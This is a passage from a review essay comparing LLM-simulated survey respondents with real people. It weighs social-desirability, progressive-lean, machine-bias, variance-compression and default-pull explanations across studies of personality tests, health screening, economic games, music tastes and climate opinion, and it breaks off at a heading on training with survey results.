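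A tendency to agree with statements may not explain why the bias shrank. The standard test mixes both kinds of statement, so the effects of agreement should partly cancel, and the shift should be clearly smaller than in a test with no reversed statements. The two shifts were about the same, at 1.22 and 1.15. Salecha and colleagues point out that reversed statements contain negations and probably differ in meaning from the originals in ways that reversing the score doesn't capture.

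The study has a more serious limit for anyone building a silicon sample, because the models had no persona and the 1.20 is the difference between two sets of answers from the same model. Measuring a signed bias would require a human mean. The answers to single statements also don't show a model's true personality. They were all fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, so GPT-4 may have been noncommittal about isolated statements and more definite when it had some context. Even so, the definite answers were flattering, and changing only the questionnaire's layout shifted the results by more than a standard deviation.

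### Anxiety, depression and drinking

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used the same design with questionnaires that doctors use to screen patients. This time the prompt gave the model a minimal persona by asking it to imagine being a random member of the public. Four OpenAI models completed each questionnaire 100 times with each item in a separate prompt, and 100 times with all the items in one prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four models' average scores.

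| Questionnaire | Items alone | Items together | Published human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0 to 27) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol problems (0 to 40) | 2.5 to 13.1 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (0 to 100, higher is healthier) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the simulated person's answers indicated significantly better health when the items appeared together. The largest change was in GPT-4o mini's depression score, which fell by 11.9 points, or 3.4 standard deviations of human scores. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini's simulated person reported more drinking when the items appeared together.

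Simulated answers can shift in the desirable direction and still be less desirable than the human average. Even with all the items together, the simulated public was far more anxious and depressed than real people, with depression scores about two to four times the human mean. The simulated person looked healthier than the published norm in only two of the 16 combinations, GPT-4o on alcohol and GPT-4o mini on lifestyle. The comparison is rough, because the norms come from particular samples and the prompt specified no age, sex or country. But a researcher who used these models to estimate how common depression is would have overestimated it.

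O'Malley also considers explanations other than social desirability. A longer prompt full of symptoms may lead a model to write in a more clinical style, or a model may pick a middle option when it sees one item without context. The anxiety and depression answers fit the second explanation fairly well, since the average answer to an isolated item was at or slightly above the midpoint. The alcohol answers don't fit it, because the two GPT-4o models answered isolated items near the bottom of the scale and the two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, answered much higher.

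O'Malley still thinks the simplest explanation is that being assessed changes the models' answers, largely because Salecha and colleagues could produce the shift by naming the test. The health study did not include that condition, and until someone tests it with these questionnaires, the evidence they provide for social desirability is weaker than the size of the shifts suggests.

### A promise to answer carefully

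A study with fuller personas gave mixed results. In *Exploring Social Desirability Response Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) built personas from 1,778 respondents to the 2022 Gallup World Poll in Hong Kong, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-4 answered for each persona with and without a commitment statement, which asked whether the respondent was willing to read carefully and answer as well as they could. Such statements can make people more attentive, but also more concerned about their reputation.

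The researchers measured socially desirable answers in two ways. One was an index of 13 true-or-false statements, such as "I am always courteous, even to people who are disagreeable." The commitment statement raised the average number of desirable answers from 4.60 to 5.49. The other was a count of three good deeds in the past month: giving to charity, volunteering and helping a stranger. The commitment statement lowered the average count from 1.13 to 1.04.

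Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reproduced a subtle feature of human behavior. A promise to answer carefully might discourage people from lying, such as by claiming a donation that never happened, more than from exaggerating vaguely, such as by claiming to be always courteous. Their data can't test this, and the number of good deeds claimed fell by less than 0.1, which is too small a change to need an elaborate explanation.

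The overall levels of desirable answers are more informative than the changes. Even after the commitment statement, the personas gave the desirable answer to fewer than half of the 13 statements. In all four societies, most personas said they had helped a stranger but had neither given to charity nor volunteered. Many real respondents in Britain and America said they had given to charity, so GPT-4 made these populations look less generous than they reported being. If the model had simply favored the respectable answer, it would have answered yes to all three questions. It seems instead to have given the same typical answer to each question nearly everywhere.

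Some socially desirable answers may also be accurate simulations of how people answer surveys. Older and better-educated personas scored higher on the index of 13 statements, and earlier research has found the same pattern among people.

### Digital twins of real people

Peng and colleagues compared simulated participants with the people they represent, which most of these studies do not do. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including privacy, hiring, luxury goods and political donations.

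The twins matched people's answers poorly. Across outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.197, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Twins built only from demographic facts reached 0.145. The long profiles helped even less on a distance-based measure where 1 means a perfect match. Full twins scored 0.748, demographic twins 0.746, default answers 0.734 and random answers 0.629. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did no better overall.

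The full twins' answers were also closer to the model's default answers (an average gap of 17.5 percent of the scale) than to the answers of the people they represented (25.2 percent). Any bias in the default answers will therefore largely carry over to the twins, even with a profile this long. The twins' means differed from the human means by 0.352 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Neither this difference nor the twins' narrower spread shows the direction of the errors, so the evidence about values comes from the separate studies.

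| Subject | How the twins differed from people |
|---|---|
| Other people | More likely to think that people are fair and can be trusted |
| Health care | More willing to pay taxes to improve it for everyone |
| Self-reliance | More likely to think that people should take care of themselves |
| Choosing an employer | Cared more about sustainability and work-life balance, less about prestige |
| Sharing news | Preferred trustworthy sources, while people made no distinction |
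| Screen time | Reported less use of platforms such as Netflix and TikTok |
| Hidden fees | Knew more about them and wanted more government regulation |
| Hiring by algorithm | Less averse to it |
| Targeted advertising | Felt it violated their privacy less |

Several of these differences favor the social desirability account. Trusting others, checking the source of a story and watching less television make a respondent look good without placing them on the left or right. Support for taxes and regulation fits both social desirability and a progressive lean, but the answer on self-reliance fits a progressive lean poorly. The greater acceptance of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising doesn't clearly fit either account, because these opinions are neither especially respectable nor especially left-wing. Peng and colleagues' description of the twins as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology"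 summarizes the answers fairly but does little to explain them.

The twins also gave too many correct answers, a tendency that Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They showed far more knowledge than their human originals of fees and how recommendation algorithms work, and they more often chose the answer that showed good judgment with numbers, even though the prompt told the model to allow for human cognitive limitations and biases. Social desirability could explain this, since correct answers make a respondent look good, but a simpler explanation is that the model failed to leave out knowledge that the person it was simulating lacked.

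The results on rational choice were less consistent. An option became more popular with people, but not with the twins, when the researchers added a similar but worse one (the attraction effect). People also tended to stay in a green energy plan when it was the default, while the twins showed no such effect. With organ donation, however, the twins followed the default strongly and people did not. The effect of defaults on organ donation is a famous finding, so the model may have reproduced the published result instead of predicting how these people would behave. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of a compromise effect (a preference for the middle option) as a sign of hyper-rationality, but their human participants didn't show one either.

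The researchers preregistered all 19 studies, the 164 outcomes and the main measures of accuracy, so the weak correlations do not result from selective reporting. They also preregistered 31 broader comparisons, such as whether twins and people differ in their attitudes to redistribution, but did not predict which way the twins would err. They identified ideological bias and hyper-rationality as general patterns only after seeing the results, so these patterns are exploratory and the examples that support them are a selection. In other comparisons, including how fair people find surcharges and demographic targeting in advertising, the twins' average answers closely matched the human ones.

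The evidence on social desirability itself is even weaker. In another exploratory analysis, the correlation between twins and people was lower on outcomes where social desirability was salient. This shows that the twins were worse at reproducing how people ranked relative to one another on those outcomes, not that they gave more desirable answers. Peng and colleagues cite only "descriptive evidence", without a formal test, for the claim that twins tend to give the more desirable answer.

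### Sharing and cooperating in games

Economists study generosity with simple games, and early models often played them more generously than people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting, whatever the other chooses. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time, against 37 percent for people in laboratory experiments. It was also fairer than people in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say.

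Like the personality study, this experiment measured the model's own preferences, not how it plays in character. The model also had no money to lose by being kind, so the comparison with paid participants favors the model.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in games. In most of them, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the solution that game theory recommends. Fairness and game theory can conflict, however, so these results don't show the consistent direction that Teo sees in them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Theory recommends offering the smallest possible amount, so a model that moves closer to theory becomes less generous, whereas the social desirability account predicts fair offers.

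The studies in Teo's list also suggest that kindness varies from model to model. Over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while Llama 3 cooperated less. More recently, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models as proposers and found that only four were consistently more generous than people.

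### Liking too much music

Enthusiasm is another way to make a good impression. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer many times for each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey of participation in the arts, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. The survey asked whether people liked to listen to each of 17 kinds of music. On average, real respondents liked 24 percent of them, and simulated respondents liked 40 to 46 percent. The table shows the percentage who liked each of several genres.

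| Genre | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 99 | 95 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| Classical | 28 | 56 | 47 | 54 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 76 | 89 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 45 | 61 |
| Latin | 18 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have made them too ready to say yes. Their data can't separate politeness from mere agreement, because in every question a yes meant liking the music. The survey had no reversed statements like those in the personality test.

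Neither tendency explains which genres the models got wrong. All three models understated the public's liking for Latin music, reggae, and Asian, African and Middle-Eastern music, and two of the three understated it for opera. A respondent trying to seem open-minded or cultured would have claimed to like these genres. Exaggerating the majority's taste would explain the error on classic rock, which about half of the public liked, but not the errors on folk or gospel, which most people did not like.

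Racial stereotypes explain more of the pattern. The simulated respondents' tastes depended on race far more than real people's did. The models greatly exaggerated how much more white people like folk, bluegrass and country, and how much less they like reggae. Since most Americans in the survey were white, these exaggerations would inflate the totals for the first three genres and reduce the total for reggae. They don't explain the result for gospel, which was less popular among white respondents than among others in the real survey. In the models' answers, at least three-quarters of the whole sample liked it.

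## The case that the errors have no common direction

Some models overstate the public's liking for gospel and understate its liking for reggae. Neither a progressive lean nor social desirability bias explains these errors. Some researchers think this irregularity is normal. In their view, simulated participants are often badly wrong, but the direction of the error on one topic doesn't predict its direction on the next.

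### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues named this pattern machine bias and contrasted it with social bias. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, describe social bias as the assumption that models mainly reflect the views of dominant social groups. If that were so, a model's answers would be closest to those of the same groups across topics. For example, a model that answered like affluent graduates on immigration would also answer like them on religion, work and family.

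Boelaert and colleagues found that models had a strong bias on each topic and that their answers varied little, but the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a later test of models as survey respondents, describes the same pattern in answers to the World Values Survey. Boelaert and colleagues conclude that critics were right to distrust silicon samples, but "probably not for the right reasons", and that models cannot replace people in research on opinions.

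The word "random" applies only between topics. The signed bias on a topic t has two parts:

signed bias(t) = μ + b(t)

Here μ is the bias common to all topics, and b(t) is the additional error specific to topic t, which averages zero across topics. On the progressive account, μ is positive and large enough to be noticeable despite the variation in b(t). On the machine bias account, μ is close to zero and the values of b(t) are large. Simulating more people reduces neither part. If a silicon sample has a bias of half a point on immigration, it will still be off by half a point with 10,000 participants, but the smaller margin of error will make the wrong figure look more trustworthy. If μ is zero, a researcher who subtracts a standard "green correction" from every result will make more estimates worse than better.

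The argument is incomplete, because a model that favors no social group may still favor a value position. A group can lean progressive on one topic and conservative on another. Black Americans, for example, support government spending more on average than White Americans do, and are also more religious. A model that always gave the progressive answer would resemble them on spending but differ from them on religion. If researchers looked only at which group the model matched, its bias would seem to change with the topic, even though its values stayed the same.

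Ivetta and colleagues had six models answer 15 World Values Survey questions about economics and well-being, in character as people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. The simulated average differed significantly from the human one in 85 of 90 comparisons. In 61 percent of cases, the average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the true mean than the simulated average was. With 16 people, this rose to over 86 percent. Part of the error may come from the mix of personas, since the researchers wrote one for every combination of age, class, education, sex and country, however rare. The comparison measures the size of the errors but does not show whether they share a direction.

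The surveys from Singapore and South Korea are compatible with machine bias. Seven of the eight largest errors in Singapore were progressive, but they came from only two topics, immigration and private life. If the direction of error in each topic were random, the two would match half the time, so two topics are far too few to rule out chance. In South Korea the direction changed even within one topic. Simulated Koreans put the environment ahead of growth too often and renewable energy ahead of flood protection too rarely.

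### Order, labels and evenly spread answers

Some of the variation between topics may come from the layout of the questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, the newest of which were versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. The researchers assigned no persona and compared the models' first-token probabilities with the records of about 3.2 million people.

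Every model's choices depended heavily on which answer was labeled A, and the smallest models tended to pick one letter almost regardless of the question. One survey question is whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In the researchers' illustration, a model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11 when A means yes, and gives A 0.80 and B 0.15 when A means no. When each pair is rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of a yes is 88 percent in the first order and 16 percent in the second. The average is 52 percent, although very few people have given birth in the past 12 months.

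After the researchers averaged over different orders in this way, the base models' answers were close to an equal split on every question, even those that nearly all people answer the same way. Tuned models' answers were less evenly split but not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Both faults can produce a bias with no fixed direction. A model that prefers option A seems to lean green if the green answer comes first, and the opposite way if it comes last. Answers split equally among the options average to the middle of the scale, so they understate support for popular causes and overstate it for unpopular ones. On a five-point scale, the signed bias would be −1.2 where the public's mean is 4.2, and +1.2 where it is 1.8.

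These results also weaken some of the early evidence for a progressive lean. A model with evenly spread answers will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. In the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used, the groups that base models had seemed to match best, such as moderates, had the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to match badly, had the least evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift of tuned models toward liberals could be an artifact too. Unless its favorite answer changed with the order of the choices, that is harder to accept for text-davinci-003, which usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer.

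This mostly no longer applies, because researchers who simulate survey participants usually assign the model a persona and often sample written answers, which tend to vary too little rather than too much.

### Answers that vary too little

Variance compression can explain a lean in simulated answers without any bias in values. On some of the immigration questions in Singapore, giving nearly everyone the most common answer could by itself have made the public look too favorable. If most people rejected a green policy, the same compression would make the simulated public look too hostile to it. Compression toward the most common answer moves the mean toward the majority's side, whichever side that is, while compression toward the average would leave the mean unchanged.

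Bisbee and colleagues made an early case against silicon samples in 2024. According to Suchecki and Florès's *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), they found that synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and when it was run. Newer models still have trouble reproducing how much people's answers vary. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated answers reproduced the ranking of 22 questions by average answer fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), but the ranking by how far people disagreed much less well (0.31). In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether people were registered to vote, but it gave nearly the same answer for everyone on politically sensitive questions, such as what the United States should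 do about Gaza.

A model's answers can have low variance even if it uses the persona. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated participants from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona included the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their ratings of 21 personal values, such as caring for nature or following traditions. Two models then answered 15 questions about attitudes, and the researchers measured how much of the variance in the answers could be predicted from the persona. The table sets the total variance of the human answers at 1.

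| Part of the variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predictable from the persona | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The simulated answers varied less overall, but the persona accounted for two to three times as much variance as it did among people. The models lacked the disagreement found among people who fit the same description. Asking GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas did little to restore it, since the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the unpredictable variance among people.

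*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same exaggeration in simulations of American and international surveys. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Across the four models tested, gaps between groups were two to four times too wide. A company that used the simulation to decide which group of Americans to target would have picked the wrong one in half the cases.

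So compression has to explain two different patterns. Answers *within* a group are nearly always too similar, but differences *between* groups can be either too small or too large. Which of these happens affects whether the simulated public leans in one direction.

### American opinion on climate change

In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models made the opinions of different groups too similar. They gave six models, from the small Gemma-3 4B to GPT-5, the age, race, sex, education, income, ideology, party, region and religiosity of each of 978 people from a national survey of December 2024. The models answered 20 questions about climate change for each person.

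The simulated answers had 28 percent less variance than the real ones (a standard deviation ratio of about 0.85). They generally overstated concern about climate change in groups that had little of it and understated it in groups that had a lot. A progressive lean explains the overstatement but not the understatement.

Kim and colleagues report that the models underestimated concern among very conservative respondents, and by more than for any other ideological group (a coefficient of −0.077, on a scale where 1 is the full range of answers). This seems to be an exception to the pattern, because compression should have made these respondents look too concerned.

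Some of this tension comes from how the researchers calculated the coefficient. It compares the error for very conservative people with the error for moderates, holding other traits constant, so it doesn't show how far the simulated answers were from the real ones. Among White respondents the coefficient was −0.065, but the raw gap for very conservative people was only −0.011. If other traits made little difference, simulated White moderates must have been about 0.05 too concerned, while simulated very conservative White people were nearly right. The raw underestimate was large among very conservative Black respondents, at −0.155. But the sample included only 105 Black respondents, and if about one in eleven was very conservative, as in the whole sample, that figure comes from roughly ten people.

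A stereotype may explain the rest. A model may associate "very conservative" with less concern about climate change than most such people have. But relative to moderates, Llama 3 overestimated the concern of conservatives (+0.075), while GPT-5 underestimated it (−0.027). A researcher who had used only one of these models could have reported the direction of its error as a general finding.

The results for Black Americans conflict with an earlier study of the same survey series. Kim and colleagues found that the models overestimated Black respondents' concern by 0.030 relative to White respondents' concern, and also overestimated the concern of most Black subgroups in absolute terms. The earlier study, *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 underestimated Black Americans' belief in global warming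 in the 2017 and 2021 surveys.

Kim and colleagues think the mix of men and women could explain the difference. In their data, Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men, but the models produced the opposite pattern, so the error for Black respondents as a whole depends on the sample's mix of men and women. This can't explain much, because both studies used nationally representative surveys, so the mix should have been similar.

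The contents of the persona are a likelier cause. According to George Mason University's summary of the earlier study (2024), when the prompt contained only demographic facts, nearly every simulated American believed that global warming is happening, compared with about 73 percent of real Americans. That left little room to underestimate belief in any group. The summary reports the underestimate for Black Americans in the most accurate version, whose prompt also described how important the person found the issue, how often they discussed it and whether they knew of the scientific consensus. Kim and colleagues left such information out. The models, years and questions also differed, but the error for a single group may well have changed direction because the researchers described its members differently.

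### A pull toward the default answer

One simple mechanism can produce a lean, compression and a change of direction between topics. Suppose a model's answer is a blend of the group's real view and the model's default answer, which on worry about climate change is 4.0 on a five-point scale:

simulated mean = 0.6 × group's real mean + 0.4 × 4.0

Half of this invented public are skeptics, with a mean of 2.0, and half are greens, with a mean of 4.6.

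| Group | Real mean | Simulated mean | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 2.00 | 2.80 | +0.80 |
| Greens | 4.60 | 4.36 | −0.24 |
| Whole public | 3.30 | 3.58 | +0.28 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 2.60 to 1.56. The greens come out less green, as liberals did in Kim and colleagues' study, but the public as a whole comes out greener because the skeptics were further from the default and moved more. The signed bias is always 0.4 × (4.0 − real mean), so its direction depends on whether the real mean is above or below the default. If the public's mean were 4.3, the same green default would produce a bias of −0.12.

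If the model has a different default answer on each topic, the direction of its errors will seem random to someone who sees only the errors. But each error follows from a default that the researcher could have looked up. For example, if the default on a tax question is 2.5 and the public's mean is 3.30, the bias is −0.32.

In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) found direct evidence of such a pull in conversations. They assigned each of two simulated speakers an opinion, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, on one of 12 statements and had them argue for five rounds. The speakers' opinions usually moved toward a fixed point, mostly in the first round. That point was generally close to the model's answer when it had no assigned opinion. On climate change, vaccines and the shape of the earth,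 the fixed points were near the end of the scale that matches the scientific consensus. On matters of taste, such as pizza versus sushi, they were closer to neutral.

The pull was observed in conversations rather than surveys, and it was weaker in the two more capable models, GPT-4o and Grok, where the other speaker's arguments tended to have more influence. But some speakers failed to hold an extreme opinion even before the conversation began, which is much like a model failing to adopt a persona in a survey. The digital twins whose answers were closer to the model's default than to their human originals' answers also suggest such a pull.

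The simple blend always narrows gaps between groups, so it can't explain gaps that are too wide. It could explain them if it used the model's stereotype of each group's view instead of the group's real view. Suppose conservatives really average 2.8 and liberals 3.6, but the model's stereotypes put them at 1.5 and 4.8. With the same weights and the same default, the simulated means are 2.50 and 4.48. The gap is now about two and a half times too wide, conservatives come out less concerned than they are, and the average still rises, from 3.20 to 3.49. This would fit both Chen and colleagues' inflated gaps and the underestimate for very conservative respondents. But if the stereotypes and defaults can take any value, the mechanism can fit almost any result, so it is only useful if researchers measure the defaults separately.

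### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts make different predictions on questions where the green answer, the respectable answer, the majority's choice and the model's default come apart.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Progressive lean | Errors go left on most political topics, even where the progressive answer is unpopular and no more respectable than the alternative |
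| Social desirability | Errors flatter the respondent on questions with no political side, and go right where the conservative answer is more respectable |
| Machine bias | The direction of the errors on one set of topics is no help in predicting the direction on another, whatever else the researcher knows about the model |
| Compression toward the most common answer | Errors favor whatever most people in the group already think |
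| Pull toward the default | Each group moves toward the model's default answer, and groups further from it move more |

In Singapore, the model's errors on divorce and homosexuality ran opposite to the public's leaning, which is evidence against the explanation that models shift answers toward the most common one. The underestimate of American liberals' environmental concern is evidence against a progressive bias that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, but not against a pull toward a pro-environment default.

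Machine bias and a pull toward the default are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because under both, the direction of the errors can change with the topic. Only a pull toward the default would make that change predictable. A researcher could test for this by asking the model each question without a persona and comparing its answer with even a rough estimate of the public's. The comparison should predict the direction of most errors if the pull is real, but do no better than chance if the errors are random in Boelaert and colleagues' sense.

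## The case that richer profiles and further training remove the lean

If the lean comes from a pull toward the model's default answer, more information about each person should weaken it. A model given only someone's age, sex and party may fill the gaps with that default. In the invented climate survey, each group's simulated mean gave 60 percent weight to the group's real view and 40 percent to the default, and the simulated public came out 0.28 points too worried. If fuller profiles raised the weight on the real view to 80 percent, the error would fall to 0.14. Training a model on real survey results might also help by changing the default.

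The extra information probably has to come from people. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), Yu, Zhou and colleagues had three models write it instead. They took 100 respondents to the World Values Survey and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. For each fact about a respondent, such as sex or education, the model wrote five claims that such a person might make about the question. It then answered the question with a summary of those claims in the prompt. The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate. The share of GPT-4o mini's answers that exactly matched the respondent's fell from 40 to 30 percent on gender and stayed at 41 percent on politics.

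On half of the questions, the models wrote claims for only one side, whatever the person's background. For example, their claims always supported a government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, which isn't a typical progressive position. When a model produces the same view for everybody, having it write more about that view won't improve the simulation.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

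Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected the information from people. They first posted the study with simulations by GPT-4o, then rebuilt every simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 for the 2026 revision.

An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants talked about their life stories, families, work and views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of Americans, took a Big Five personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistently people answered.

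Claude Opus 5.5 simulated every participant from five profiles. The table compares the results on the GSS. The error in means is the average absolute difference between the simulated and human means, and the last column is the average signed error on questions related to ideology. Both are in human standard deviations.

| Profile | Exact matches | Error in means | Simulated SD / human SD | Partisan lean |
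|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.03 liberal |
| A paragraph by the participant | 59.7% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.12 liberal |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.03 liberal |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.01 conservative |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.01 conservative |

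The demographic profile was nearly useless for telling people apart, since giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent of the time. The combined profile closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic profile's accuracy and people's consistency in their own answers, and it halved the error in means. To keep the model from looking up the answers, Park and colleagues dropped 27 questions that also appeared in the interview and removed from the survey profile whichever questions the model was answering.

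For 200 participants, simulations given only demographics matched the model's default answers 75 percent of the time and the real person's answers 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the default less often (64 percent) and the person more often (73 percent), as the optimists' account predicts.

This result is also the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found with their digital twins, which stayed closer to the default even with more than 500 earlier answers in the prompt. A better model doesn't explain the difference, because when Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, the combined profile added 12.1 percentage points of accuracy over demographics, almost the same as the 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5.

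A more likely explanation is that the profile covered subjects close to those of the questions. The survey profile contained the person's other GSS answers, and someone's views on spending for schools and health predict their views on spending for welfare well. Claude Opus 5.5 read the profiles of 200 participants and judged whether each one stated or implied the answers to be predicted. The survey profiles did so for 55 percent of answers and the interviews for 41 percent. Peng and colleagues asked their twins about new subjects, such as luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, on which earlier answers probably revealed much less.

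### A partisan lean close to zero

The partisan lean was tiny even when the profiles contained only demographics. On 92 questions related to ideology, the simulated answers were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.05. This is strong evidence against a large, general progressive lean in Claude Opus 5.5, at least on these questions. It also means that the interviews can't be credited with removing a lean, since there was hardly any without them.

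But the demographic profile included the person's party and ideology, so the model didn't have to guess their politics. When the model instead used paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves, many of which presumably left politics out, the lean was 0.12. That is still small, but four times as large as with the demographic profile, for the same model and the same people. A study whose personas contain only age, sex and education could well find a larger lean.

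An average near zero can also result from large errors that cancel out. With demographics alone, the typical question was off by 0.31 standard deviations in one direction or the other. That figure covers a somewhat different set of questions from the partisan comparison, but the two results together look a lot like machine bias, with large errors on individual topics and little common direction.

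Errors can cancel within a question too. The average absolute correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.38 with the combined profile. The simulated participants' attitudes were therefore too predictable from their politics. If simulated liberals are too liberal and simulated conservatives too conservative by similar amounts, the whole sample won't lean, but a researcher who studies only conservatives will get the wrong answer.

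Richer profiles did less to correct another tendency that Peng and colleagues had noticed, an overly favorable view of other people. Park and colleagues combined three questions, on whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, into an index from −1 to 1. The real participants averaged −0.16. The demographic simulation was 0.14 too favorable. With survey answers instead, it was 0.28 too favorable; with the interview, it was 0.08 too unfavorable; and with both, it was 0.11 too favorable.

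The simulations also did not exaggerate every respectable attitude. None overstated confidence in science by more than 0.01 on a similar index, and all understated confidence in institutions.

### Generosity in games for money

The economic games are the main exception to the optimists' case. In the public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Each dollar returns only fifty cents to the contributor, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In this study, second players returned 47 percent of the tripled amount on average, so first players would have earned the most by sending everything.

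The table also includes an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, that Park and colleagues trained further on other participants' answers.

| | People | Opus default | Opus, demographics | Opus, interview and survey | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent in the trust game | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% | 90% |
| Share given to the public good | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% | 90% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% | – |

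Park and colleagues use the five games to measure hyper-rationality. For each game, they find the choice that would have earned the player the most and calculate how much closer the simulated average is to that choice than the human average is. They count the difference as zero if the simulated average is further away, then average over the games. The demographic simulation scored 0.042 and the combined one 0.043, compared with 0.013 when people played a second time. By this measure, the simulations stayed closer to earnings-maximizing choices than people did, and two hours of interview did not change that.

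The measure gives a misleading picture of how the simulated players behaved, though. Nearly all of the 0.043 comes from the public goods game, where the shortfall of 0.18 adds 0.036 after division by five. In the trust game, the simulated players sent less than people did, which was less profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the demographic simulation cooperated far too often, but that error adds nothing to the measure because defecting pays better. These choices look more like the model's default, which was to hand over half the money and always cooperate, than like those of someone calculating their own earnings.

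The interviews and survey answers did move the simulated players away from the default in the prisoner's dilemma. When errors in both directions count, the combined profile removed 42 percent of the demographic simulation's error, and almost all of that reduction came from the prisoner's dilemma. According to Claude Opus 5.5, no interviewee said how they would play, and the transcripts gave a basis for a guess in only about 5 percent of cases.

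After its training, Qwen was too generous, sending and contributing 90 percent, but its hyper-rationality score of 0.044 was almost the same as that of the model that was too tight-fisted. Trust was profitable in this study, so sending too much in the trust game counts as rational under this measure. Qwen sent 0.22 too much, which is 0.044 after division by five.

The direction of a prosocial bias depends on the model and its training, and sometimes on the game. The bias may not reflect a value at all. The trained Qwen gave nearly every simulated participant the same answer in the games, so its apparent generosity could be variance compression.

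### Training on survey results

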